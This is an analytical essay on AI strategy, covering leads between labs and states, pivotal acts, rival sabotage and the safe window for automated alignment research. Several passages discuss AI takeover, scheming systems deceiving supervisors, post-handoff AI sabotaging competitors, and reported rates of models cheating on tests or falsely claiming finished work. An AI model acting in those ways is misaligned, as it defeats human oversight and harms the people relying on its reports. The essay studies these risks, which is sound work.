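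In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's gradual picture, in which the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project could still win. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought Germany in 1939 would have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, and progress speeds up 10 to 100 times, a future lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive. He put the chance that one project or AI would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

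The United States' lead of six to nine months over China would be worth 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress were 40 to 60 times as fast as it was then. Kokotajlo imagined a leading project whose lead had shrunk to six months, which he compared to 15 to 150 years in the old economy. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make six months worth only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below 30.

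The comparison with Germany also overstates the leader's advantage. A country 30 years ahead is ahead in everything, including factories, aircraft, fuel and trained soldiers. An AI project six months ahead has a better AI, but its physical technology and infrastructure are otherwise no better than its rivals'. It would have to turn its software advantage into a physical one before they caught up, and building things takes time even with excellent designs.

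Kokotajlo later withdrew part of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader knows 120 useful ideas that its rival doesn't, and the rival finds 10 a month, the lead is a year. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, the rival finds 100 a month, and the same 120 ideas give the leader a lead of about five weeks.

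He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most useful ideas are public, a strong wind is also pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. A project that produces only a small share of the world's progress would therefore find it very hard to keep a lead of several years through a takeoff. Kokotajlo still thought one company might gain a decisive advantage if it was doing about 30% of the strategically important research when a takeoff of several years began.

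The review also narrowed Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano. It quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its own government, because it might gain control of it through lobbying and activism backed by advanced AI. That may be possible, but it would take extra time, and a project planning a pivotal act would have to do both within the same lead.

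A decisive advantage has to exist when the act begins, after the leader has already spent part of its lead on safety. A project that starts six months ahead and takes three months of safety delay has a system only three months better than its rival's by the time it acts. If it needs to be G months ahead to override everybody else, the requirement becomes

L ≥ D + max(A, G)

because the remaining lead must cover both the length of the act and the margin of superiority, and the larger of the two decides. The table applies Yudkowsky's minimum delay. It assumes an act that takes one month and, in the last column, a G of four months, which is roughly Kokotajlo's most optimistic figure.

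| Corner-cutting build | Minimum safety delay | Lead needed if being ahead is enough | Lead needed if G is four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 2 years | 12 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| 4 years or more | 24 months | 25 months | 28 months |

The American lead over China might be long enough for the six-month build, or for the one-year build if the act met no serious resistance. A single company's lead over its nearest American competitor, which is weeks according to the public record, is long enough for none of the builds. If G is three years, the other end of Kokotajlo's range, no measured lead is nearly long enough. Even these assumptions are favourable, because Yudkowsky's delay is a minimum and the one-month act is only an illustration.

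### What rivals do when they see it coming

This section has so far assumed that rivals carry on at their own pace while the leader prepares to stop them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rival states would intervene. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They expected a state that saw a rival nearing sole control of superintelligence to treat this as a threat to its survival and sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

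Sabotage can erase a lead by delaying the leader. In the example at the start of this section, the leader finished on 1 May and the rival on 1 July. An attack that set the leader back three months would move its finish to 1 August, a month after the rival's, even if the rival had not sped up. A state with no advanced AI of its own could also carry out such an attack, so a pivotal act has to succeed against every government capable of sabotage as well as every competing laboratory.

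States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programs before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. But a state can only use sabotage to counter a rival's lead if it sees the lead in time. A company's progress in algorithms is much harder to observe than a reactor, and a project can spread its computing over many sites. A state might also hold back because it feared war, or misjudge how close its rival was. The threat of sabotage therefore pushes a project towards secrecy without making a pivotal act impossible. Christiano, however, thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over covertly.

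As Critch described, being open about the plan frightens competitors into hurrying. If a rival would have needed six months and fear makes it work 20% faster, it needs only five. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch expected those competitors to try to carry out their own pivotal acts first, so some of them might skip precautions. He also worried that such a project would have to employ developers willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. A chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it to pursue a different idea of the greater good.

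It is uncertain how much the fear would speed rivals up. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to hurry, and a company already working at full speed could not go much faster. The effect would probably be larger on governments, which could still give their national projects much more money, electricity and secrecy.

### How much time the act buys

A pivotal act that stops every other AI project still leaves the world with a limited AI and an unsolved alignment problem, so the delay has to last at least as long as the remaining alignment research. A ten-year delay is enough if the research takes eight years, but if it takes fifteen, the danger returns five years before the research is finished. Yudkowsky preferred acts that would hold rivals back for as long as necessary, so that nobody had to predict how long the research would take.

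Stopping all rival AI projects may not end the time pressure. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes a case in which the act succeeds completely. A group of people repeatedly enhance their own intelligence, testing each new method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They then build a limited AI that copies them into computers, permanently protects them from every outside threat and keeps them sane. They have unlimited time. A majority vote can launch a "sovereign" AI, which would act in the world on its own to pursue a chosen goal. A majority can also take away members' votes.

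After a while, the most recently enhanced quarter of the members realize that the latest method has changed their values. If the others find out, they may vote to exclude this group. The group's best chance of influencing the final goal is to launch the sovereign AI before that happens, using an existing proposal that nobody has examined thoroughly. They need support from other members, but they are the cleverest people there and probably the most persuasive. They could even argue honestly that waiting is dangerous, since a later enhancement might change someone's values without anyone noticing.

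Launching early is dangerous because even a well-known proposal can have a serious fault that nobody notices for years. The essay's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In this prominent published version, a simulated parliament of all people negotiates the outcome. For a long time, nobody noticed that this would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

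The story is meant as a counterexample to the belief that removing outside competitors guarantees enough time. It is a weak prediction because it needs many particular things to happen, and each added detail makes it less likely, as the essay acknowledges. A simpler case in the same essay also serves as a counterexample, with far fewer assumptions. An ordinary population controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds vote can launch a sovereign one. A majority large enough to win that vote is slowly shrinking. If it has 70% support and loses one percentage point a year, it will fall below two-thirds in a little over three years. Its members then have a reason to act within three years, even though no rival is threatening them.

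Real institutions face this kind of time pressure. An elected government in control of the limited AI would face an election within a few years, and might prefer to settle the long-term future before its opponents could. A dictator would be thinking about age and successors. The winners could try to prevent a rush by having the limited AI refuse any launch for, say, fifty years. But they would first have to agree on that rule, and a faction that expected to lose influence in that time would have good reason to oppose it.

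## The window that automated alignment research needs

A project that automates alignment research instead of attempting a pivotal act doesn't have to overpower anyone, so it may need a smaller lead. But its rivals keep advancing while it works, and it needs enough time inside the safe window to finish.

The window opens when AI systems can first do useful alignment research and closes when their successors would be too dangerous to build with the methods known by then. Both points are defined by AI ability, so the time between them depends on how fast AI moves from one level to the other.

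### The two edges

How capable an AI must be to open the window depends on how much of the research it has to do. Carlsmith's standard is an AI that matches top human experts across all the cognitive work. *What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, focuses on the first AI that speeds up research considerably, for example tenfold. People might still have to solve the hardest problems with such a system.

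Carlsmith also sorts research by how people judge the results. In much of the work on making AI more capable, they only need to see whether a score went up. In what he calls normal science, they can check experiments and proofs by well-established methods. In conceptual research they can do neither, and have to judge the results by thinking about them. His main examples are philosophy and futurism, where people have rarely reached agreement. Alignment research contains a lot of normal science and some conceptual research, so the window could open for experiments well before it opens for conceptual research. Carlsmith would begin with the experiments and have the automated researchers look for better ways to judge everything else. For instance, they could study how an AI's behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks people can't check.

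The upper edge of the window depends on the methods available. A project that can reliably detect scheming can safely build a more capable system than one that can't. Successful research raises the upper edge, which widens the window for further research. If the research fails, the edge stays where it was and the next system may be beyond it.

How long a window of a given width lasts depends on how fast AI capabilities improve. Suppose the window is nine points wide on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 18 points a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in mid-2026, AI passes through it in six months. If AI systems make AI development three times as fast, the passage takes two months. The nine points are a made-up figure, since nobody knows the real width, and an index of general performance doesn't measure how dangerous a system is.

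Developers also improve AI in steps. If a company's next model is 12 points better than its last, it can skip a nine-point window. The company would then have one model too weak to help and another too dangerous to use. To use the window, it would have to train a model of intermediate capability, which it might have no commercial reason to do.

### Whether the edges are in the wrong order

Sceptics doubt that there is a window at all. They think the most important research is conceptual, such as working out how to make a system far more intelligent than people safe without being able to test the answer on a weaker one. An AI that could do this would need to have ideas that the best human researchers have missed, pursue them over long periods, and understand in detail how AI systems work and how people supervise them. The same abilities would help it deceive its supervisors or design a successor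 that served its own goals. The project would therefore have to trust the AI before it had the research that was supposed to justify that trust.

People who want a worldwide halt to AI development, rather than just a slower and more controlled takeoff, tend to hold this view. It resembles Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because on both views an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak for the job.

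Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of human control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts. Such an AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, so that its successors would share its goals. He concludes that, for at least some time before a loss of control, somebody would probably have an AI capable of doing the research.

The sceptics can accept most of Carlsmith's argument. He claims that an AI dangerous enough to take control can do alignment research, and they claim that any AI able to do the research is also dangerous enough to take control. If both claims are true, the two abilities arrive together and there is no window. Carlsmith's argument makes it unlikely that AI will become dangerous long before it can do the research, but it doesn't show that the research ability comes first.

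Carlsmith's answer to the remaining problem is that an AI with dangerous abilities need not behave dangerously. It might not scheme by default, or people might detect and prevent the scheming. A project might even get good research out of AI systems that do scheme, though Carlsmith finds this option quite scary. In any of these cases, the window would extend past the level at which an AI could take control if it tried. But a project relying on this has to get the first capable system right using only the methods that people and weaker AI have developed.

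The disagreement therefore depends heavily on the order of the work. If experiments are enough to produce a trustworthy expert-level researcher, the conceptual work can wait until that researcher can help. If somebody has to solve the conceptual problems first, the sceptics are probably right. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, favours a controlled takeoff and thinks people can plausibly get essential safety work from AI systems they keep under control. He thinks this may hold even for systems moderately better than humans, particularly if they are superhuman only in certain fields, but he has said he isn't confident of it.

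If the edges of the window really are reversed, extra time between them doesn't help, because there is no safe level at which to use it. Carlsmith thinks people could then either refrain from building superintelligence or enhance human researchers, for example by copying their brains into computers. He thinks weaker AI researchers could still help persuade people to stop, by producing evidence that the situation is this bad.

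### Two ways to get time inside the window

A project can get time by passing through the window slowly or by stopping inside it. The first way needs no restraint if AI progress happens to be slow. The second means spending the lead. If W is the width of the window, v is the speed of progress and h is the length of the halt, the time inside is

W/v + h

Rivals limit how long the leader can halt (h). If the nearest careless rival enters the window L months after the leader and moves through it at the same speed, it reaches the upper edge L + W/v months after the leader entered. The leader can therefore halt for at most L months before the rival builds a system beyond that edge.

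If getting through the window takes two months, a leader with a six-month lead can halt and have up to eight months there, four times as long as it would have without halting. If it takes three years, the same lead adds only a sixth. A lead is therefore most valuable when progress through the window is fast. But a six-month lead measured today may be shorter by the time the leader reaches the window, as Kokotajlo came to accept.

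*What's the short timeline plan?* is about what a company should do if it expects AGI by 2027 and refuses to delay by more than three months. In the essay's timeline, an AI can replace a top researcher in 2027, companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028, and billions of AI systems with superhuman general abilities are at work in 2030. If the window opens in 2027 and closes between 2028 and 2030, the company has one to three years without stopping, and a three-month halt would lengthen that by at most 25%.

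The hope in the essay is that the AI would do the equivalent of 100 years of human safety research in less than a year, so even a short stay in the window might be enough. The essay assumes that only one or a few projects are close to AGI, that the US government protects them, and that their best models are not open to the public. Security matters because a thief who copies the model has no obligation to use it for safety research or to stay below the window's upper edge. One weakness in the premise, which the essay acknowledges, is that a company that won't wait longer than three months might refuse to pay for the plan's other precautions.

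### How much time each plan assumes

OpenAI's Superalignment program set the best-known deadline for automated alignment research. The program allowed four years, including the time needed to build the automated researcher, so only the time left after that would have fallen within the safe window. If building the researcher had taken three years, it would have had one year to work. The deadline is now only of historical interest, because OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

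Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, started from how much time different people would be willing to make. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) describes plans ranging from strong international cooperation to almost no effort, and gives his estimates of the risk of AI takeover under them.

| Plan | Who makes the time | Time assumed | Estimated takeover risk |
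|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (2023) | OpenAI | 4 years, including building the researcher | No estimate |
| Plan A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | 10 years | 7% |
| Plan B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Between 7% and 75% |
| Plan C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Between 7% and 75% |
| Plan D | A small team inside the company | No set lead, only limited computing power | Between 7% and 75% |
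| Plan E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

Plan A allows for large investments in safety and a slow takeoff. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* later described a similar plan in a scenario where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Plan B, the US government secures enough lead for a concentrated safety effort. In Plan C, a company uses the lead it already has and aims for a quick handoff, even if the result is "janky".

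Plan D is for a company that gives safety little support. A small team uses its limited computing power to reduce the worst risks, get as much research as it can from the AI systems and prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort, and people's time is best spent building political will.

These risk estimates are Greenblatt's personal judgements. Nobody can measure how often AI takes over after a ten-year slowdown, and 7% is more precise than the evidence allows. They do show that he thinks the most cooperative plan reduces the risk by about nine-tenths compared with almost no effort, but still leaves a risk that most people would consider unacceptable in any other technology.

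Greenblatt weighed the risk under each plan against the chance that the world would be in a position to follow it. He concluded that, despite the low risk under Plan A, people should work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This implies that the most useful preparation is for a window of months, or for no reserved time at all.

The two-to-nine-month lead in Plan C is close to the American lead over China at the end of 2026, but longer than any lead the public record supports for one American company over its nearest American competitor. A company could still have that much time if its closest competitors were also careful, because the deadline would then depend only on the careless projects further behind.

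### A roadmap for a lead of 1 to 12 months

In 2026 Greenblatt and Larsen wrote a roadmap for the company in Plan C, with a slightly wider range for the lead. They assume that the leader is responsible and willing to slow down for several months, and that an American or foreign competitor will overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stops. They also apply the roadmap to a government that regulates its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. The relevant lead is then the country's.

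They call the roadmap a very rough draft and don't claim it makes a company safe. They write that an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome with so little time. They recommend the roadmap as the best use of a short lead, but expect companies to do something much less sensible.

The roadmap has three capability thresholds. The lowest is initial transformative AI, at which AI speeds up the labour in AI research and development about threefold. Below this level, Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI to be neither a major threat to human survival nor a great help with safety research. Above it, AI systems could be scheming and capable enough to cause serious trouble, but they are also very useful. This threshold is roughly the lower edge of the safe window.

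The next threshold is minimum-handoff AI, the lowest level of general ability at which a handoff could work. With some narrow improvements, AI at this level can automate both AI development and continuing technical safety work. The threshold concerns only ability, so a system can reach it and still be badly misaligned. In that case, the company must not hand anything over to it yet.

Maximum controllable AI is the most capable AI that a company can still control without an excessive burden. It is the roadmap's closest equivalent to the window's upper edge, but it isn't an exact match, because a company might safely use a more capable AI that it couldn't control if it had good reason to trust the AI's goals.

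By default, the company keeps improving its AI until it reaches the minimum-handoff level, then pauses and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy and good at safety work. It pauses this late because more capable AI gets more research done per month, and because the company can study the kind of system it will have to trust. Suppose AI makes safety research three times as fast at the first threshold and ten times as fast at the handoff level. A five-month pause at the first threshold then produces as much research as 15 months without AI, and the same pause at the handoff level produces as much as 50 months. These speeds are invented, and waiting helps only if the company reaches the handoff level without a disaster.

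Greenblatt and Larsen would change the timing in some cases. A company with a large lead can also pause earlier, since it will still have months of lead left when it reaches the handoff level. Poor security can be another reason to slow down early. If China is progressing mainly by stealing American models and algorithms, and the American companies coordinate, they lose almost none of their lead by slowing down, because China slows too. The American companies might then advance at the pace China could manage by itself.

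In other cases, a company might go beyond the minimum-handoff level without handing over if it had strong reasons to believe that its AI systems would not scheme at the higher level, or if more capable AI would speed up the research. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that more capable AI would speed it up, because they expect the work at that stage to go only as fast as people can understand it.

In terms of these thresholds, the sceptics' fear is that the maximum controllable level is lower than the minimum-handoff level. If so, the company cannot safely reach the point at which it would pause under the roadmap. It could stop at the limit of control, but it would then use up lead there with less useful AI. Greenblatt and Larsen think that under Plan C it is probably better to accept some risk of losing control earlier, so that more time remains to make the handoff safe.

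The conceptual part of alignment research could cause this problem. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about AI being bad at open-ended work that is hard to check, such as AI safety and philosophy. If a handoff requires that work and AI learns it late, AI might already be enormously good at speeding up AI development when it reaches the minimum-handoff level. Rivals with similar AI would also be moving fast, so the same gap in ability would amount to fewer months of lead.

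### Keeping some lead for after the handoff

The company must not spend its whole lead on the pause. After the handoff, the AI systems build their own successors and handle the competition, and they need time to do it safely. If h is the length of the pause and D is the safety delay that remains after the handoff, the plan needs

h + D ≤ L

Suppose a company reaches the minimum-handoff level on 1 January and its nearest careless rival will reach it on 1 September. The company pauses until 1 July, then hands the work to its AI with two months of its lead left. If its AI needs three months longer to build the next systems safely than to build them carelessly, the rival overtakes it. The company should have paused for five months at most, or found a faster way to make the successors safe. With a lead of only one month, a three-week pause would leave little more than a week.

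The AI systems can respond to this race in several ways. If they find an alignment method that requires few extra resources, they can give it to competitors, who would have no reason to refuse it. If safety still requires substantial resources, they must stay ahead of everyone, get governments to regulate competitors, or sabotage them. Sabotage amounts to a pivotal act, so a project that chose automated research to avoid a pivotal act could still need one, and would have to start it with only the lead left over from the pause.

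A company could also use up its entire lead and let a rival overtake it. It would then put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever carried out the handoff. By giving up its lead, the company would show governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously. But the rival might use the research badly or not at all, and Greenblatt and Larsen think a chief executive would be unlikely to agree to fall behind.

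The enhanced researchers that Carlsmith considers don't fit into this timetable. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that AI could help people achieve whole-brain emulation within three to five years, given a huge, well-funded effort that might eventually cost trillions of dollars. Plan C's lead is far too short for that even at its upper end, and Plan B's lead of one to three years at most matches the low end of the estimate.

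### What another year of lead is worth

Larsen has suggested comparing strategies by plotting the likelihood that alignment succeeds against the years of lead spent at takeoff. The curve would show how much an extra month or year improves the odds. If alignment is easy, the curve starts high and stays nearly flat, so a long delay gains little. If today's methods are hopeless, it starts low and stays low for years. Between those cases, it rises steeply at some point, and the best strategy depends on how much lead time it takes to reach that point.

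An example with invented numbers shows why the shape matters. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of success with no lead time used, 45% with six months and 90% with ten years. A campaign for a company pause has an 80% chance of getting the six months, and a campaign for an international agreement has a 20% chance of getting the ten years. If either campaign fails, no lead time is used.

- Company pause: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 30% = 42%
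- International agreement: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

The pause and the agreement give the same chance of success. If six months raised the chance of success to 60%, the pause would give 54% and be clearly better. If six months raised it only to 35%, the pause would give 34% and the agreement would be better. People who agree about the politics can therefore choose different strategies because they disagree about how much research can be done in the first few months.

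Larsen expects a lead of years or decades to be substantially better than no lead. He argues that giving up on a long, controlled takeoff would require believing a very strong version of the claim that current plans are doomed. That would mean believing the curve barely rises even over years of work with capable AI.

Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of avoiding takeover with no lead and a 93% chance with ten years, but his plans differ in more than time, which explains some of the 68-point gap. A world that could agree on Plan A would probably also spend more on safety, guard its models better and put more careful people in charge, so giving a careless company ten extra years would raise the chance by less. We also can't tell from two points on such a curve whether most of the improvement comes in the first year or the last five.

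Larsen said he and his colleagues were trying to survey the thinkers they most respected about the shape of the curve. They don't seem to have published any results. Such a survey would show how far informed people disagree, but its answers would still be judgements and could depend on whom the organizers chose to ask. Measuring how quickly AI systems solve alignment problems whose answers people can check would give better evidence, though less evidence about the conceptual problems that worry the sceptics.

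The curve counts lead spent at takeoff because the value of a delay depends on when it happens. During a year's halt inside the window, researchers have capable AI to help them and a more relevant system to study, whereas before the window opens they have to work almost alone. Supporters of an early halt answer that people could still choose a slow takeoff when the halt ends. Larsen's main worry is that they might no longer be able to. In war games he and his colleagues ran, agreements to hold AI back often broke down, and a halt that collapsed before the window opened would leave the projects racing through the window.

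## How far AI labour can shorten alignment research

A month inside the safe window is more useful if AI systems can do more alignment research in it. The hope in the plan for short timelines was to complete 100 years of human safety research in less than a year. AI can achieve that only if it speeds up nearly all of the work, because the parts it doesn't speed up soon take up most of the time.

### Why more researchers may not help

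Nate Soares of MIRI argued that a thousand people working for a year can't replace a few people thinking for decades on alignment. In his simplified example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and extra people can't finish any of them sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. An advance that brings AGI two years closer would leave the 25-year pieces unfinished when AGI arrives, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

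Soares expected research to need serial time wherever progress depends on having the right concepts. He doubted that anyone could produce something like general relativity without years of rethinking the basic ideas. He also thought technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, until a younger generation learns the techniques and finds a new approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years would be too short however many people joined the field.

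Soares's figures are invented, and his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where work is unusually hard to divide. He accepted that many people can observe an AI system's behaviour in parallel. Engineers also divide their work well, which is one reason technology advances quickly in wartime. But engineers need a well-defined problem, and people who agree with Soares think that alignment isn't one yet.

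The usual reply is that AI researchers will be faster as well as more numerous. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person would do 25 years of pure thinking in six months, whereas hiring more people doesn't make each person think faster. Companies also train new models every few months, so the field might not have to wait for young researchers to grow up. But new models may not bring new ideas, and copies of the same model tend to share their biases. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

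### How much a speed-up saves

Suppose that people alone would need T years for a body of research. AI does most of it k times as fast, but a share s still takes as long as before. The research then takes

T × (s + (1 − s)/k)

years. Computer engineers use the same relation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. With T = 10 years, s = 10% and k = 50, the research takes about 14 months. If s is only 1%, it takes less than four months. The table gives the time for ten years of human research at other values.

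| Slow share (s) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 50 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 10% | 23 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 30% | 44 months | 38 months | 36 months |

When s is 10%, replacing an AI that is 50 times as fast with one that is 1,000 times as fast saves only about two months, because the tenth of the work that AI can't speed up takes a year by itself. Halving s to 5% instead would save almost six months. However fast the AI is, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/s, so fitting 100 years of research into less than a year requires s to be below 1%.

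By the same arithmetic, at k = 50, six months is enough for a little over four years of human research if s is 10%, and almost 17 years if s is 1%. This also weakens the reply to Soares, because if a tenth of his 25-year piece of research consists of waiting for experiments or for other people, the work would still take almost three years instead of six months.

The formula assumes that the slow work and the fast work are done one after the other. People might instead check one result while the AI produces the next, but in the 14-month example even perfect overlap would save only two months, because the slow work takes 12 months by itself.

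A project can't find k by counting its AI workers either. Economists' usual models of automated research assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion each time. Trammell argues that this fails for very large numbers. However many engineers join a robot factory, its productivity won't double within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise this limit on speed, but somebody has to develop them. AI workers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump, after which the limit could matter again. He writes that researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit would rise.

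### What stays slow

Some experiments, such as those that involve training a model, are slow because they have many steps and each step needs the result of the one before. More chips let a project run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each experiment. Experiments on how an AI behaves over weeks of work take weeks, unless researchers find a shorter test that predicts the result.

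Human checking is slow because AI doesn't make people read or think faster. If AI systems finish 50 studies a week and the staff can properly examine five, the other 45 must wait or go unchecked. A project could speed up much of this work by letting AI systems do the checking. But it would then depend on those systems' judgement, and people might have no independent way to discover that the judgement was bad.

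In conceptual research, an AI can produce arguments about the nature of goals or deception very quickly, but people have to think those arguments over before they can rely on them, and they may still disagree after years. Most of the delay therefore comes from judging the research. This means s depends partly on how much people choose to trust AI systems before a handoff.

### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

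Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in May 2026 that research done by AI will be harder to judge than research done by humans. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a project in which each generation of AI helps people research the alignment of the next. The project's final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the project deploys the new AI, which then helps to assess its own successor.

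They assume that the first AI is not scheming, so it does not sabotage the research. They also set aside projects that fail to find a solution and know it, and worry instead about a project that fails while its evidence indicates that it has succeeded.

Such an error can arise in "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so asking more people doesn't reliably give a better answer.

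Every safety assessment contains at least two tasks of this kind. First, researchers have to judge how an advanced AI would behave by studying substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because they can't safely put the real system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Second, they have to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be linked. Suppose each of ten papers has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

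Human researchers make both kinds of error too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find, partly because developers train AI on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model being examined would recognise the test from the name. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are more correlated than those of separate human teams. The copies also produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

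Current systems already misreport their work on hard tasks. In their developers' tests, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People can easily catch many of these errors because the code doesn't work, but a mistaken interpretation of an honesty test has no such obvious sign.

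Scientists have often corrected bad judgements by continuing to experiment. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment undermined the idea in 1887, and Einstein's theory of special relativity replaced it in 1905. That 18-year delay did no serious harm, but an alignment project may first discover its error from the behaviour of a misaligned AI it has already deployed.

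A project that accepted this argument would have to spend more time checking. In the earlier example, ten years of research took 14 months, including 12 months of slow work. If the harder errors required another year of human checking, the total would rise to 26 months. The project could reduce how much people have to read by asking an AI to distil a large body of research into a few new studies. Bowkis and colleagues suggest scoring those studies by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from them.

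They see two ways to make AI reliable at tasks people can't judge. Developers could train it on easier tasks and rely on the ability carrying over, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. The first requires knowing how training carries over, which is difficult to test when nobody can grade the harder task. The second still leaves questions such as how relevant an experiment is, and existing methods for recombining the parts don't account for correlated errors.

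The argument shows how a careful project could be badly wrong, but not how often this would happen. It is strongest on linked errors, because more research of the same kind can't fix them. How much extra checking a project needs is an empirical question, and Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to investigate it. For instance, one team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

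### Beginning with research people can check

Carlsmith proposes beginning with research that experiments or formal methods can check. This could partly address these problems, because that research could produce better ways of judging the rest. An AI can run experiments on other AI systems at computer speed and with full access to their internal workings, advantages that neuroscientists don't have when studying the human brain.

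Many of these experiments would test a method of judgement on questions with known answers. Researchers could have one AI argue for the true answer and another for a false one, then see whether an uninformed judge picks the right side. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with its help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether a new method helps people find them.

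Companies also have commercial reasons to solve part of the problem, since they want AI to do hard-to-evaluate work in medicine and business strategy. Carlsmith warns that the solutions might come too late, or only with more dangerous systems. A company that misjudges capability research may lose a training run and try again, but it may not get another chance after a mistake in a safety assessment.

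Bowkis and colleagues want similar experiments, so the two sides agree on much of the practical work. They disagree about how far success will carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them. An AI trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns what those tests measure, which may not be honesty. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy expert-level AI researcher without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that the safety case for the AI would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

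His order of work saves time even if he is too optimistic about the last step. A project can finish the checkable research quickly, when s is small, and leave its human experts free for the judgements that only they can make.

### Two experiments with automated researchers

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 used the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research with and without an automatic test of success.

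*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. These included deception, power seeking, giving in to a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

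For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

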